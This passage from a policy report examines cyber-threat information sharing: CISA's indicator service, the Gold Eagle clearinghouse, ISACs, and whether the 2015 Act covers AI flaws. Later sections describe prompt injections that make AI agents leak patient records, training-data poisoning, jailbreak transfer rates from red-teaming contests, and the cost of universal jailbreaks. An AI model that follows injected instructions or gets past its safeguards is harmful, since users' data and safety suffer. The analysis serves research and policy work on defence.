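| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The inspector general's 2024 report found that indicators fell by 93% from 2020 to 2022, according to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. Most of the lost indicators had come from a single federal agency, which had shared about 9 million and then stopped over security concerns, according to SC Media. The number of participants fell from 304 to 135 over the same period, which the auditors blamed mainly on CISA doing too little to recruit and keep organisations. The Record noted that information about the programme's funding was missing.

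In 2020, the DHS Office of Inspector General had already advised CISA to get participants to share more, finish upgrading the system, and hire staff for training and outreach.

The recovery in 2024 was as fragile as the earlier peak. A private security platform joined that March and began passing on indicators from its customers. It supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants and 83% of the federal one, more than 4 million entries in each. The annual total seems to add the collections together, so an indicator that went into both would count twice. Without this platform, the total falls from 10.3 million to about 2 million at most. The government service, which had legal backing, came to rely on even fewer contributors than the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, where ten members had supplied 90% of members' contributions.

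Sharing more information had not guaranteed its quality either. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* described an audit of 2019 and 2020, when participation and sharing were rising towards their peak. The auditors found that the information was not always good enough for participants to identify or stop an attack. Li and colleagues had likewise found that larger feeds were not reliably faster or more accurate than smaller ones.

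For the 2025 report, the auditors approached 135 participants. Only 10 replied, none of them federal agencies, and they said they found the service useful. People who value a service are more likely to answer questions about it, and nobody checked how many attacks the indicators had stopped.

Automated Indicator Sharing costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of its 105 participants. That is about the price of one of the cheaper original feeds in Bouwman and colleagues' list. The comparison is a little unfair, because an ISAC counts as one participant and may pass the indicators to hundreds of members. Still, the annual bill is about three times what CISA used to give the National Vulnerability Database, which has hundreds of thousands of users. CISA told the auditors that it had no near-term plan to close the service and would finish weighing its costs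 and benefits by June 2026.

### Gold Eagle

Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, called for a clearinghouse to handle the large number of software flaws that AI models were finding. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) records that the administration launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with companies that volunteer. It covers vulnerabilities that AI finds in software but does not cover jailbreaks of AI models.

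A bank that runs an AI model over a free software library and finds forty possible flaws might submit them to Gold Eagle, which is meant to check whether they are real and merge any that others have already reported. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) reported that submissions that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure then open cases in VINCE, where CERT/CC can bring in the software's makers. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, quotes CISA's advice that people with a traditional disclosure should keep using VINCE directly.

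Officials have described the order of these steps inconsistently. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the White House had said that VINCE itself would receive the reports. A finder who had read both accounts might not know where to report first.

One official also told reporters that engineers from industry and government would rank the flaws and fix them, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. In July, officials were still building a way to send details of the flaws to the organisations that needed them without a leak.

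Experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive a month after the launch doubted several parts of the plan. The order directs the clearinghouse to coordinate scanning to avoid duplicate searches of the same code. Moussouris pointed out that it can only coordinate those who join, and that researchers elsewhere will scan what they like. She thought it was more realistic to stop federal agencies from duplicating one another's scans. Lorenc thought the worry about false reports was a little out of date, because organisations that use Mythos and similar models have become much better at telling real flaws from invented ones.

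They also questioned whether the Treasury should lead. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which gave the department a reason to be involved. But Moussouris said that finders and makers had decades of trust in CERT/CC and working relationships with CISA, and that the Treasury had no such relationships. Alex Stamos, security chief at Corridor, an AI coding security company, saw no need for a new body and wanted the government to restaff CISA.

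Several of these critics work for companies with a stake in the answer. Chainguard has its own coordination project, Athena, as do IBM and Red Hat with Lightwell and the Linux Foundation with Akrites. Lorenc said he and the others hoped to work with the clearinghouse, and he saw a clear role for government in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. An agency can also know from intelligence work which industries foreign hackers are about to attack, which software companies can't easily match.

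A central store of unpatched flaws is an attractive target. Moussouris asked why an attacker would break into a thousand software projects one at a time when a single break-in could yield all their secrets. The leak problem from the example of the ten deployers would be far larger here, because the store would hold thousands of warnings at once. Finders may also be wary because the Department of War includes the National Security Agency, which kept the flaw behind EternalBlue secret for years. Clear public rules on who may read a report before a patch exists would help to settle this concern.

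Companies also have legal reasons to hesitate. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reported a lawyer's warning that a bank that submits flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security official now at Keeper Security, said companies had little detail about how the government would protect them, especially if they reported a flaw with no fix. The administration was relying on the 2015 Act for that protection, but the law was due to lapse on 30 September.

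There is little evidence of results. The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities, but gave no numbers. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was still unclear how much value the clearinghouse would create. Moussouris urged officials to record a baseline immediately, such as how long a typical flaw now takes to reach the vendor and then be patched. Without one, Gold Eagle could publish a large count of reports, as Automated Indicator Sharing did with indicators, and nobody could tell whether users had become safer.

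### More flaws found than fixed

Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the year's total of recorded vulnerabilities had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to AI. In May, the Commerce auditors had projected a total of more than 60,000 for the year. New records have arrived at an average of about 9,500 a month, nearly double the most that NIST has ever enriched in a month. If NIST were still trying to enrich every record, its backlog would grow by at least 4,500 a month instead of 740.

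VulnCheck put the share of these flaws that attackers exploit at about 1.4%, much the same as before the surge. That is roughly 1,400 of the year's first 100,000. NIST's analysts could enrich that many in under two weeks at their best pace if they knew which ones to choose. But the surest sign that attackers will exploit a flaw is that they have already exploited it, so enriching exploited flaws first does little for the earliest victims. Because the share has held steady while the total has doubled, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too.

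Enrichment only helps users decide what to patch, and somebody must first write the patch. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes a critical review of the ledger by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of the total had a recorded fix. The true share may be higher, since a maintainer can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. Some of the reports may also be only a few weeks old. But even with five times as many fixes, about four in five of the reported flaws would still be open.

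A clearinghouse can ease this problem up to a point. Suppose the volunteers behind a free library have 100 hours a month between them, and that checking a report takes one hour and writing a patch takes five. If they receive 100 reports of 40 different flaws, they spend all their time checking reports and fix nothing. If a clearinghouse merges the duplicates first, checking takes 40 hours, and the remaining 60 are enough for 12 patches. That leaves 28 flaws unfixed, and more reports will arrive the next month. Clearing all 40 would take 240 hours, so the volunteers need either more people or patches that arrive with the reports. AI models can both find flaws and write patches, though a maintainer still has to check that a patch doesn't break something else.

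In March 2026 Mandiant reported that exploits came an average of seven days before patches, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In 2023 its estimate was five days after the patch. Both averages cover only flaws that attackers exploited. For such flaws, a user who installs every patch on the day it comes out may now be a week too late, and faster enrichment of published flaws would not help. Early protection of the kind that TippingPoint sold would help, provided that a defender finds the flaw before an attacker does.

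### Compulsory reports in Europe

The EU Agency for Cybersecurity opened the European Vulnerability Database in May 2025, a month after the scare over the CVE contract, although an EU directive had required one since 2022. It gives each flaw a European number, shows the matching CVE number, and highlights flaws that attackers are using. It gives Europeans a second place to look up flaws, but it takes much of its content from the American CVE list and would lose one of its main sources if that list closed.

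Unlike the four American services, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act compels software makers to report. The duty took effect on 11 September 2026. A company that sells software or connected devices in the EU must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. It must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The reports go to a national emergency team and to the EU agency at the same time, and the team can delay passing them to other countries if sharing them more widely would be dangerous.

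The European rule should bring in reports from makers that would rather keep quiet, while Gold Eagle can only invite them to report. The rule leaves out the great majority of flaws, which no attacker has used yet, and it does not pay anyone to write a patch. But its narrow scope also limits what a thief or a spy agency could gain from the reports, because at least one attacker already knows about each flaw before any government hears of it. The Cyber Safety Review Board worried about China's two-day rule because it covers flaws that attackers may not know about.

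## The record of sector sharing centres and the law that protects them

The EU now requires software makers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. In the United States, sharing threat information is mostly voluntary, and many companies do it through their industry's sharing centre, or ISAC. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) shields them from some lawsuits over that sharing. Interviews and one large set of platform records show fairly well who takes part, but there is much less evidence on how many attacks the sharing has stopped.

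### One planned centre became more than twenty

In 1998 Bill Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, on protecting services such as banking and electricity, most of which private companies run. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Governance Structures* (Sedenberg and Dempsey, 2018) recounts that the directive told a national coordinator to encourage companies to set up one centre for the whole private sector. The centre would collect their reports, pass them to a new office at the FBI, and send the government's warnings to industry. Instead, each sector formed its own centre, apparently because firms in the same business were thought to face the same attackers. By 2018 there were more than 20. In 2015 Barack Obama encouraged similar groups that span industries. Some of these serve a region, such as north-eastern Ohio, and others deal with a single problem.

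The financial centre, FS-ISAC, is the usual example of success. Sedenberg and Dempsey attribute its early progress partly to geography, because the industry had a hub in New York and security staff at the banks knew one another. The banks also had a reason to help each other, because they compete but trade with each other every day, and each suffers if another can't complete a trade. By contrast, the firms in Gordon and colleagues' model care only about their own breaches, and they stop sharing as soon as they are free to.

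Denise Anderson, who now runs the health centre, Health-ISAC, told a conference that banks were also reluctant at first to put their names to what they shared, which discouraged others from sharing (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). She said the banks' centre made sharing easier, and that members contributed more when they saw who else was contributing. This is one leader's recollection, but it matches Gal-Or and Ghose's prediction that a firm which commits to sharing first will lead others to share.

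The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) serves state and local governments. Until 2025, its funding came from a very different source than that of the other two.

| Centre | Members | Who pays | What members receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC | Banks, credit unions and other financial firms, 7,000 of them in October 2017 | Members | Reports from other members, smaller sub-groups for sensitive matters, advice to act on |
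| Health-ISAC | Hospitals and other health organisations | Members | Threat alerts, daily reports compiled from public sources |
| MS-ISAC | State, local, tribal and territorial governments, about 18,000 of them before the cuts | Mainly the federal government until 2025, members since then | Alerts, monitoring, guidance on security, including that of AI systems |

The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, runs MS-ISAC. Federal money allowed it to serve a village water board on the same terms as a large state. In March 2025 CISA cut about $10 million a year from this support, and the remaining federal agreement ended on 30 September. CISA said it would help state and local governments directly, through grants and its own free tools. According to a notice in the Center's *Cybersecurity Quarterly Summer 2026* (2026), it had already started charging for membership on 23 June 2025, and older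 mentions of free services no longer apply.

MS-ISAC therefore survived the loss of its main funder by charging members, which suits some better than others. A state government can pay out of an existing security budget, but a small town may not have one, and it is also the member least able to judge what it would lose by leaving. Kannan and Telang's model predicts that when a free service starts to charge, the users with the least to lose individually drop out. Comparing the number of paying members of each size with the earlier total of 18,000 would show how closely towns and counties have followed that prediction.

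The members who stay may also be harmed. Many county systems connect to state systems, so an attacker who breaks into a county that no longer gets warnings may then get into a state that still does. Mohaisen and colleagues described the same danger for any group that shares warnings only with its own members.

### Vendors inside the exchange

ISACs are membership bodies with close ties to commercial vendors. Centres buy commercial feeds and pass on as much to members as the licence permits. Many also accept sponsorship from vendors or admit them as a separate class of member. The centre gets money and analysts' time, and the vendor gets access to hundreds of possible customers. A centre that depends on a sponsor may hesitate to tell members that the sponsor's feed is poor. Members have few other ways to find out, because subscribers usually cannot tell which attacks a feed missed.

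Sharing centres have also sold some of their own work to companies. FS-ISAC helped build Soltra, a system for exchanging indicators automatically, and sold it in 2016 to a company called NC4 because it had become too much of a burden to run. Some of the people Sedenberg and Dempsey interviewed were uneasy that a private company had suddenly acquired it, while others saw the sale as a sign that FS-ISAC had matured.

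Vendors also run their own exchange. Antivirus companies agreed long ago to share the signatures of malicious files and to compete on how well their products work. In 2014 security companies formed the Cyber Threat Alliance. It became a non-profit organisation with its own staff in 2017, when it had about a dozen members. Each member must contribute threat intelligence every day. Members also discuss what the data mean and compile "playbooks" that describe how particular attackers operate.

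The daily requirement deals with free-riding more directly than any rule in an ordinary ISAC. It also makes the Alliance unusual among vendors, since Galloway and colleagues found in 2026 that only about five of 30 security companies passed on the indicators they had extracted. But a daily minimum can't ensure that the contributions are useful, and a company that rarely discovers anything will struggle to meet it. Sedenberg and Dempsey noted that such exchanges, including one that Facebook runs for other large internet companies, seem to suit established firms and may leave out smaller ones.

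A small organisation can still benefit indirectly. If one Alliance member reports a malicious file on Monday, another member's antivirus product may block it on Tuesday on the computer of a dentist who has never heard of the Alliance and pays only for ordinary antivirus software. Similarly, companies that manage security for others take in data from several exchanges, use it to protect customers who have no security staff, and sometimes send back what they see on those customers' networks. This is more useful to the dentist than membership of an ISAC, because nobody in the practice would have time to read the alerts. But it provides only protection that software can apply automatically. To learn who is attacking dentists and what to do about it, the practice would have to join the exchange or pay for the report.

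### Who contributes and who only reads

ISACs seldom publish who sends them what. The best public data come from a community that Luxembourg's national Computer Incident Response Center runs on MISP, free software for sharing threat information. Members create an "event" for each threat, add indicators, and label the event so that others can find it. *Efficient Collective Action for Tackling Time-Critical Cybersecurity Threats* (Gillard, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) analyses the community's whole history up to February 2022.

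The community had 1,908 member organisations, and 1,423 (about 75%) had never contributed an event. Ten organisations had supplied two-thirds of the 39,639 events. The largest contributor had eight users on the platform and supplied 19% of all events, and the second largest had only two users and supplied 14%. The other 475 contributors had supplied an average of about 28 events each over more than 13 years.

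The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition and the US government's Automated Indicator Sharing also relied on a handful of contributors. Such dependence seems normal for bodies that share indicators, whether volunteers, a national response team or a government runs them. It need not be a failure, because members who contribute nothing use very few resources. The main danger is that the exchange could lose a fifth of its supply of indicators if a single organisation left.

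The 75% figure also overstates how many members take information without sharing any, because Gillard and colleagues could not see what members shared within private sub-groups. A bank might reasonably send its most sensitive findings to five other members and nothing to the remaining 1,900.

They then tested whether the community finished describing a threat faster as it grew. They measured the time from creation to last edit for the 22,423 events that members had marked as complete, and related it to features of the event and the community. They estimate that doubling the number of member organisations is associated with a completion time about 21% shorter, and that doubling the number of events the contributor has already completed is associated with a time about 35% shorter. Events with more indicators and labels took longer.

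Gillard and colleagues say that they could not establish causality, and their measure of time is another reason for caution. The data end in February 2022, so an event that a member created that January could have a completion time of a few weeks at most. One from 2012 could have a completion time of ten years if somebody corrected a label in 2022. Recent events will therefore tend to look faster even if nobody is working faster. Because membership grew throughout, recent events also have the most members, and the analysis has no separate term for the date. Part of the 21% could come from this alone. A fairer test would, for example, count how many events members completed within 30 days of creating them, and leave out events created in the last 30 days of the data.

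The study also cannot show whether faster descriptions prevented attacks, because a member might describe an event within an hour while the organisations under attack take a week to read the description.

### Small circles and the people outside them

The 16 practitioners and experts whom Sedenberg and Dempsey interviewed repeatedly brought up trust. A company that reports an attack has to trust that nobody will use the report against it in court, in the press or in another attack. Recipients have to trust that the report is correct, since they may block traffic based on it. Contributors also want information of roughly equal value in return. All of this is easier in a small group, and Sedenberg and Dempsey concluded that members share less information, and less sensitive information, as an exchange grows.

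Some of the most active groups are therefore tiny and nearly secret. Their members are individuals, who stay in the group when they change employers. Operations Security Trust, one of the few with a public website, accepts no applications. Existing members have to nominate someone they already work with, and some groups require recommendations from people outside the newcomer's employer. Members can then describe an attack while it is still going on and disclose weaknesses in their own systems that they would not mention to an audience of thousands.

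Large centres have tried to combine the benefits of large and small groups. In 2016 eight of the biggest US banks formed their own group, one of about two dozen sub-groups in or around FS-ISAC. A member of such a group can pass a cleaned-up version of what it shares to the whole centre. A credit union may then hear the part it can act on, though later than the group does and only if a member takes the trouble to pass it on.

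Most of the evidence that trusted groups are fast comes from their members. One buyer told Bouwman and colleagues that they are, and Sedenberg and Dempsey's interviewees gave similar accounts. Members are likely to think well of their own group, but these interviewees did not praise everything they took part in, and they complained freely about government programmes.

Small organisations rely on larger ones for much of this. Pam Lindemoen of the retail and hospitality centre, RH-ISAC, told the 2026 conference that a big enterprise almost has a duty to help smaller teams. Anderson gave an example from 2012, when hackers linked to Iran were flooding the websites of large American banks with traffic. They hit a small Midwestern bank by mistake because it shared a name with one of their targets. Members of FS-ISAC sent staff to the bank and helped it get running again.

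A warning alone would have done little for a bank with nobody to act on it, so this kind of help may be worth more than the information. But it depended on the goodwill of competitors during a crisis that threatened all of them, and the example was already 14 years old when Anderson cited it. A charity or school outside any centre has no similar claim to anyone's help.

Automation could let a centre serve many more small members, but the leaders at the conference were wary of it. Health-ISAC is looking into whether AI can send alerts and compile its daily reports faster. Lindemoen worried that AI analysis would break the chain of custody, the record of where each piece of information came from and who has handled it. She said she had not seen a product people trusted. If automated alerts are often wrong, the small teams that most need help will be the first to stop reading them, because they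 have the least time to check them.

### What the 2015 Act covers

For years, companies told Congress that fear of lawsuits stopped them from sharing, and Congress responded with the 2015 Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes its main protections. A private company that follows the Act's rules is not liable for sharing information about threats with other companies and the federal government. Exchanging this information does not break antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors. Federal and state public-records laws do not require an agency to release what a company has shared, and the Act limits how regulators can use it.

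In return, a company must remove personal information unrelated to the threat. The protection covers only the sharing, so customers can still sue over the breach itself. According to Lawfare, the Act also makes sharing the default for federal agencies, which must promptly pass threat information to one another and to the private sector.

The protection covers two kinds of information, both defined in the U.S. Code (2017). A "cyber threat indicator" is information necessary to describe or identify any of several listed things, including a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, and the harm an incident has caused. The term covers much more than the machine-readable traces that defenders usually call indicators, and would include a written account of how an attack works. A "defensive measure" is an action, signature, technique or other measure that detects, prevents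 or reduces a threat or vulnerability. It does not include hacking back, such as wiping the attacker's server.

The Act does little to loosen the licences on commercial threat intelligence. A company that receives an indicator can use it and share it further, but under the U.S. Code it must still follow any lawful restriction the sender imposed. A hospital that subscribes to a paid feed therefore cannot rely on the Act to override its licence and forward the feed to a nearby clinic.

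Sedenberg and Dempsey found no evidence that the Act had increased sharing. Several of their interviewees said it had not changed how they saw the risks. Companies also feared bad publicity and further attacks, neither of which a law can prevent, and some had become reluctant to give the government anything after Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about its surveillance. Sixteen interviews soon after the Act passed could easily have missed a modest effect, but the later record of Automated Indicator Sharing supports their finding. Its volume collapsed after 2020 and recovered in 2024 while the same protections were in force, so a change in the law cannot explain those swings.

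### A jailbreak and an AI incident under the Act

The Act does not mention artificial intelligence. To see whether it protects someone who shares a jailbreak, suppose the first developer wants to send its two rivals the researcher's paragraph of odd-looking text, which makes several chatbots explain how to culture a dangerous microbe.

The text does not seem to count as "a method of defeating a security control" under the Act, because the safeguard it gets past was there to protect people outside the computer. The Act defines a security control as one that protects against unauthorised efforts to harm the confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody tampers with data) or availability (the system keeps running) of an information system or its information. A chatbot that explains how to grow a microbe has leaked nobody's records and is still running normally.

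The developer could reply that a jailbreak harms the system's integrity by making it behave in a way its owner forbade. Courts might accept this, but it stretches the usual meaning of "integrity". Another federal statute, on the security of government computers, describes integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and a jailbreak leaves the model's stored data unchanged.

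The Act also excludes from "cybersecurity threat" any action that solely breaks consumer terms of service. Many jailbreaks come from ordinary customers typing things that the developer's terms prohibit, and if that is all they do, the exclusion seems to apply. Information about the jailbreak could still be protected, because the Act covers vulnerabilities as well as threats. But the Act defines a "security vulnerability" by whether it could help to defeat a security control, so the answer again depends on what the safeguard protects.

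Other AI flaws fit the Act much better. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as an email, and the system follows them. If the instructions make a hospital's AI assistant send patient records to a stranger, the attacker has harmed the confidentiality of information in the ordinary sense. The table applies the definitions to several cases, though a court could read some of them differently.

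| What the company wants to share | What decides the case | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text that makes an AI assistant send out patient records | Confidentiality of information | Yes |
| A way of corrupting training data so that a spam filter lets certain messages through | Integrity of information | Yes |
| The paragraph that unlocks advice on microbes | Whether the safeguard is a "security control" | Doubtful |
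| The same paragraph, after criminals use it to write malware and attack a bank | It helps to describe a threat to the bank's systems | Probably |
| A report that a chatbot told a patient to take the wrong dose, with no attacker involved | No unauthorised effort against any system | Probably not |
| A report that an attacker made a clinic's AI agent delete its appointments | Integrity and availability | Yes |

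The Act falls far short of covering AI incidents in general, as the wrong dose shows. Its list of indicators includes "the actual or potential harm caused by an incident", which could describe an overdose. But the Act protects sharing only for a "cybersecurity purpose", which means protecting a system or its information from a threat or vulnerability. A developer that warns others about a medical error is trying to protect patients, so the Act does not protect the warning. Nor does it protect warnings about a model that encourages self-harm or gives biased advice on loans, unless somebody attacked the system to make it do so.

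In the fourth case, the same paragraph of text may have no legal protection when the researcher finds it but gain some after criminals use it against a bank. A company's lawyers would prefer to know before anyone is hurt whether the text is protected.

Developers can legally share information without the Act's protection. In 2014, before the Act existed, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and similar reasoning could apply to jailbreaks. A cautious developer may still hesitate to hold regular private meetings with its two biggest rivals. Jailbreak reports often include conversations with real users, so the developer would also have to remove personal details, whether or not the Act applied.

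Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he could make a good argument that the Act's current definitions cover much of what AI requires. But he also wanted Congress to add things like distillation attacks, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of someone else's. These are hard to fit into the Act because each question may come from a paying account and look harmless. In September 2025, the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee introduced a bill to renew the Act for ten years, but it would make only minor changes for AI, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025).

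### Two lapses and very little data

Congress gave the 2015 Act a ten-year term, which ended on 30 September 2025. According to CISA guidance cited in Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), the Act lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. Congress then renewed it until 30 September 2026, and the renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry (Brown, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September But Then What*). Companies that had shared information during the lapses were therefore protected, though they could not have counted on this at the time. A temporary funding law later moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

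The lapses drew many warnings. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) wrote that sharing "may be chilled". The Congressional Research Service said that the market for some security services might collapse without the Act's explicit permissions. In November 2026, 35 business groups told Congress that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the Act provides, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). The groups' members are the companies that the Act shields from lawsuits, so they would want it renewed even if it had no effect on sharing. Law firms also have an interest in such warnings, because they sell advice on legal uncertainty.

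None of these warnings included a count of reports before and during a lapse. The closest evidence is the impression of Daniel, who heads an organisation whose members share data every day. He told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", although the uncertainty might have put off organisations thinking of sharing data for the first time or sharing more. His members' contracts required them to contribute, so they were among the companies least likely to stop. But he has an interest in the Act's renewal, which makes his report of little change more believable.

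If the Act mattered mostly to newcomers, a lapse of a few weeks would do little visible damage, and the harm would build up slowly as fewer organisations joined. It would show up in the numbers of new ISAC members and new participants in Automated Indicator Sharing. The published yearly figures for that service end in 2024, before the first lapse.

Even good monthly figures might not settle the question. The first lapse coincided with a federal government shutdown, and the same bill ended the shutdown and revived the Act, as Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* (2025) records. If companies sent CISA fewer reports that October, it may have been because they feared lawsuits or because they knew that much of the agency's staff was at home. The second lapse lasted only a few days, too short for most companies to change what they do. Exchanges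 between private companies during the first lapse would give the cleanest comparison, because a shutdown affects them least.

Daniel did notice that the government had less to offer over the year. CISA was sending out fewer alerts, and NIST was enriching only some vulnerability records. He blamed cuts in staff and funding. Even with full legal protection, a company gains little from sending reports to an agency that lacks the staff to read them.

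Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, refuses to support a long extension of the Act unless it comes with a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. This dispute has little to do with threat information. Paul objects to past work by CISA, an agency that shares its initials with the Act, and Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the two. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Starks reported that a change in committee leadership in 2027 could alter the outcome.

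Repeated short extensions also postpone any decision about AI. The think tank CNAS argued in *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) that the extensions deprive companies and government of the certainty they need to modernise sharing. Daniel suggested renewing the current text for a few years while Congress rewrites the definitions. For *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, consulted experts who named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. According to Bureaucracy Times, the experts also thought uncertainty over liability was a main reason companies hesitate to share what they know about AI tools. These are informed opinions, and companies would still fear reputational damage and copycat attacks after any change in the law.

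### Councils and compulsory sharing

Companies also need somewhere to discuss threats with officials before anyone has a specific indicator to send. From 2006 they could do this under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which the Department of Homeland Security exempted from the law that normally opens advisory meetings to the public. The department closed the council in March 2025, and its successor is ANCHOR-CI. A council with the same exemption could let a power company and an AI developer talk frankly with officials about a new kind of attack. But an exemption from open-meeting rules does not stop a customer from suing, so such a council could only supplement the 2015 Act.

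A 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, will also require companies in critical sectors to report serious attacks to CISA. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule, which has been under White House review since 1 October 2026. The Congressional Research Service points out that these reports will go only from companies to the government and will describe attacks that have already happened. Under the 2015 Act, companies and the government can all share information with one another voluntarily, including warnings before any damage is done.

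The Congressional Research Service also raises the possibility of making sharing under the 2015 Act compulsory for companies that collect a lot of threat information, such as security firms and cloud providers. This would reach the people whom ISACs and licences leave out, but it could also remove the reason for collecting the information. In the example of the ten deployers, the seller spends 60 on an analysis because two large customers will pay 90 for it. If the law made the seller give the analysis to everyone at once, those two could wait for the free copy, and the seller could not recover its 60. A rule that covered only raw indicators, or that required sharing only some weeks after paying customers had received the material, would do less harm to the business. It would also give the small deployers less, since many indicators are useless by then.

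## Tests of how far AI flaws resemble software flaws

The 2015 Act and most sharing bodies deal with software vulnerabilities such as Log4Shell. AI flaws can differ from these in whether a flaw in one product affects others, whether other people can reproduce it, whether a fix removes it completely, who has to install the fix, and how much a description helps an attacker. Since 2025, researchers have measured several of these differences, often by offering prizes to people who can break AI models.

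### Attacks that work on several developers' models

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, held a public red-teaming competition, in which people had permission to try to make AI systems break their rules. The UK AI Security Institute and several developers sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The models worked as agents, which can use tools such as an online shop or a store of medical records. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read (indirect prompt injections) succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly.

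The organisers then tried the successful attacks on other models. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, but attacks also worked across developers. With small changes, one attack worked for 45% to 58% of the forbidden tasks on three Google models, and for 33% on a Cohere model and a Meta model.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Gray Swan competition, which covered only hidden instructions. In most tasks, an attack counted only if the agent also gave the user no sign of what it had done. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models that could process them.

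| Model on which the attack first worked | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | At least 50% when rerun | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | More than 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models |

Attacks transferred mostly from strong models to weak ones. About 2.5% of rerun attacks worked on Opus 4.5, and at least a third of those had first worked on that model, so fewer than 2% of the attacks that first worked on other models carried over to it. The figures for attacks that first worked on Opus 4.5 come from only 44 examples. Participants could also reuse a successful attack on other models, which may make transfer look more common than it is.

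Attacks may transfer because rival developers train similar kinds of models on similar text. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), a study of open-weight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, attributes transfer to similarities in how models represent text internally.

When a flaw in one developer's model also appears in others, a warning about it is useful to competitors, though not equally to all of them. A developer with strong safeguards has warnings that most rivals could use, but would get few useful ones in return. Sedenberg and Dempsey found that members of information-sharing organizations want roughly equal value in return, so the developer with the most to contribute may have the least reason to join.

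The weakest developers may also gain less than the transfer rates suggest, because attackers can already break their models cheaply. In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and estimated the cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for an attack that worked in every field on xAI's Grok 4.5, and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. One more warning does little to protect a model with hundreds of known weaknesses. Other developers already defend against every class of weakness FAR.AI found, so they could help more by sharing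 their defences.

### How contests differ from real attacks

Dziemian and colleagues gave participants more information than most attackers would have. They could read the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A criminal who sends a poisoned email to a hospital's assistant may not know what tools the assistant has. The researchers therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit for attacks that get only one turn. Attackers who can continue the conversation and adapt might do better.

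Prizes also affect what people try. The 2025 contest partly rewarded the number of successes, which encourages participants to repeat whatever works. In the 2026 contest, one person submitted all 63 entries in the largest group of near-identical attacks. These attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios, across nine models.

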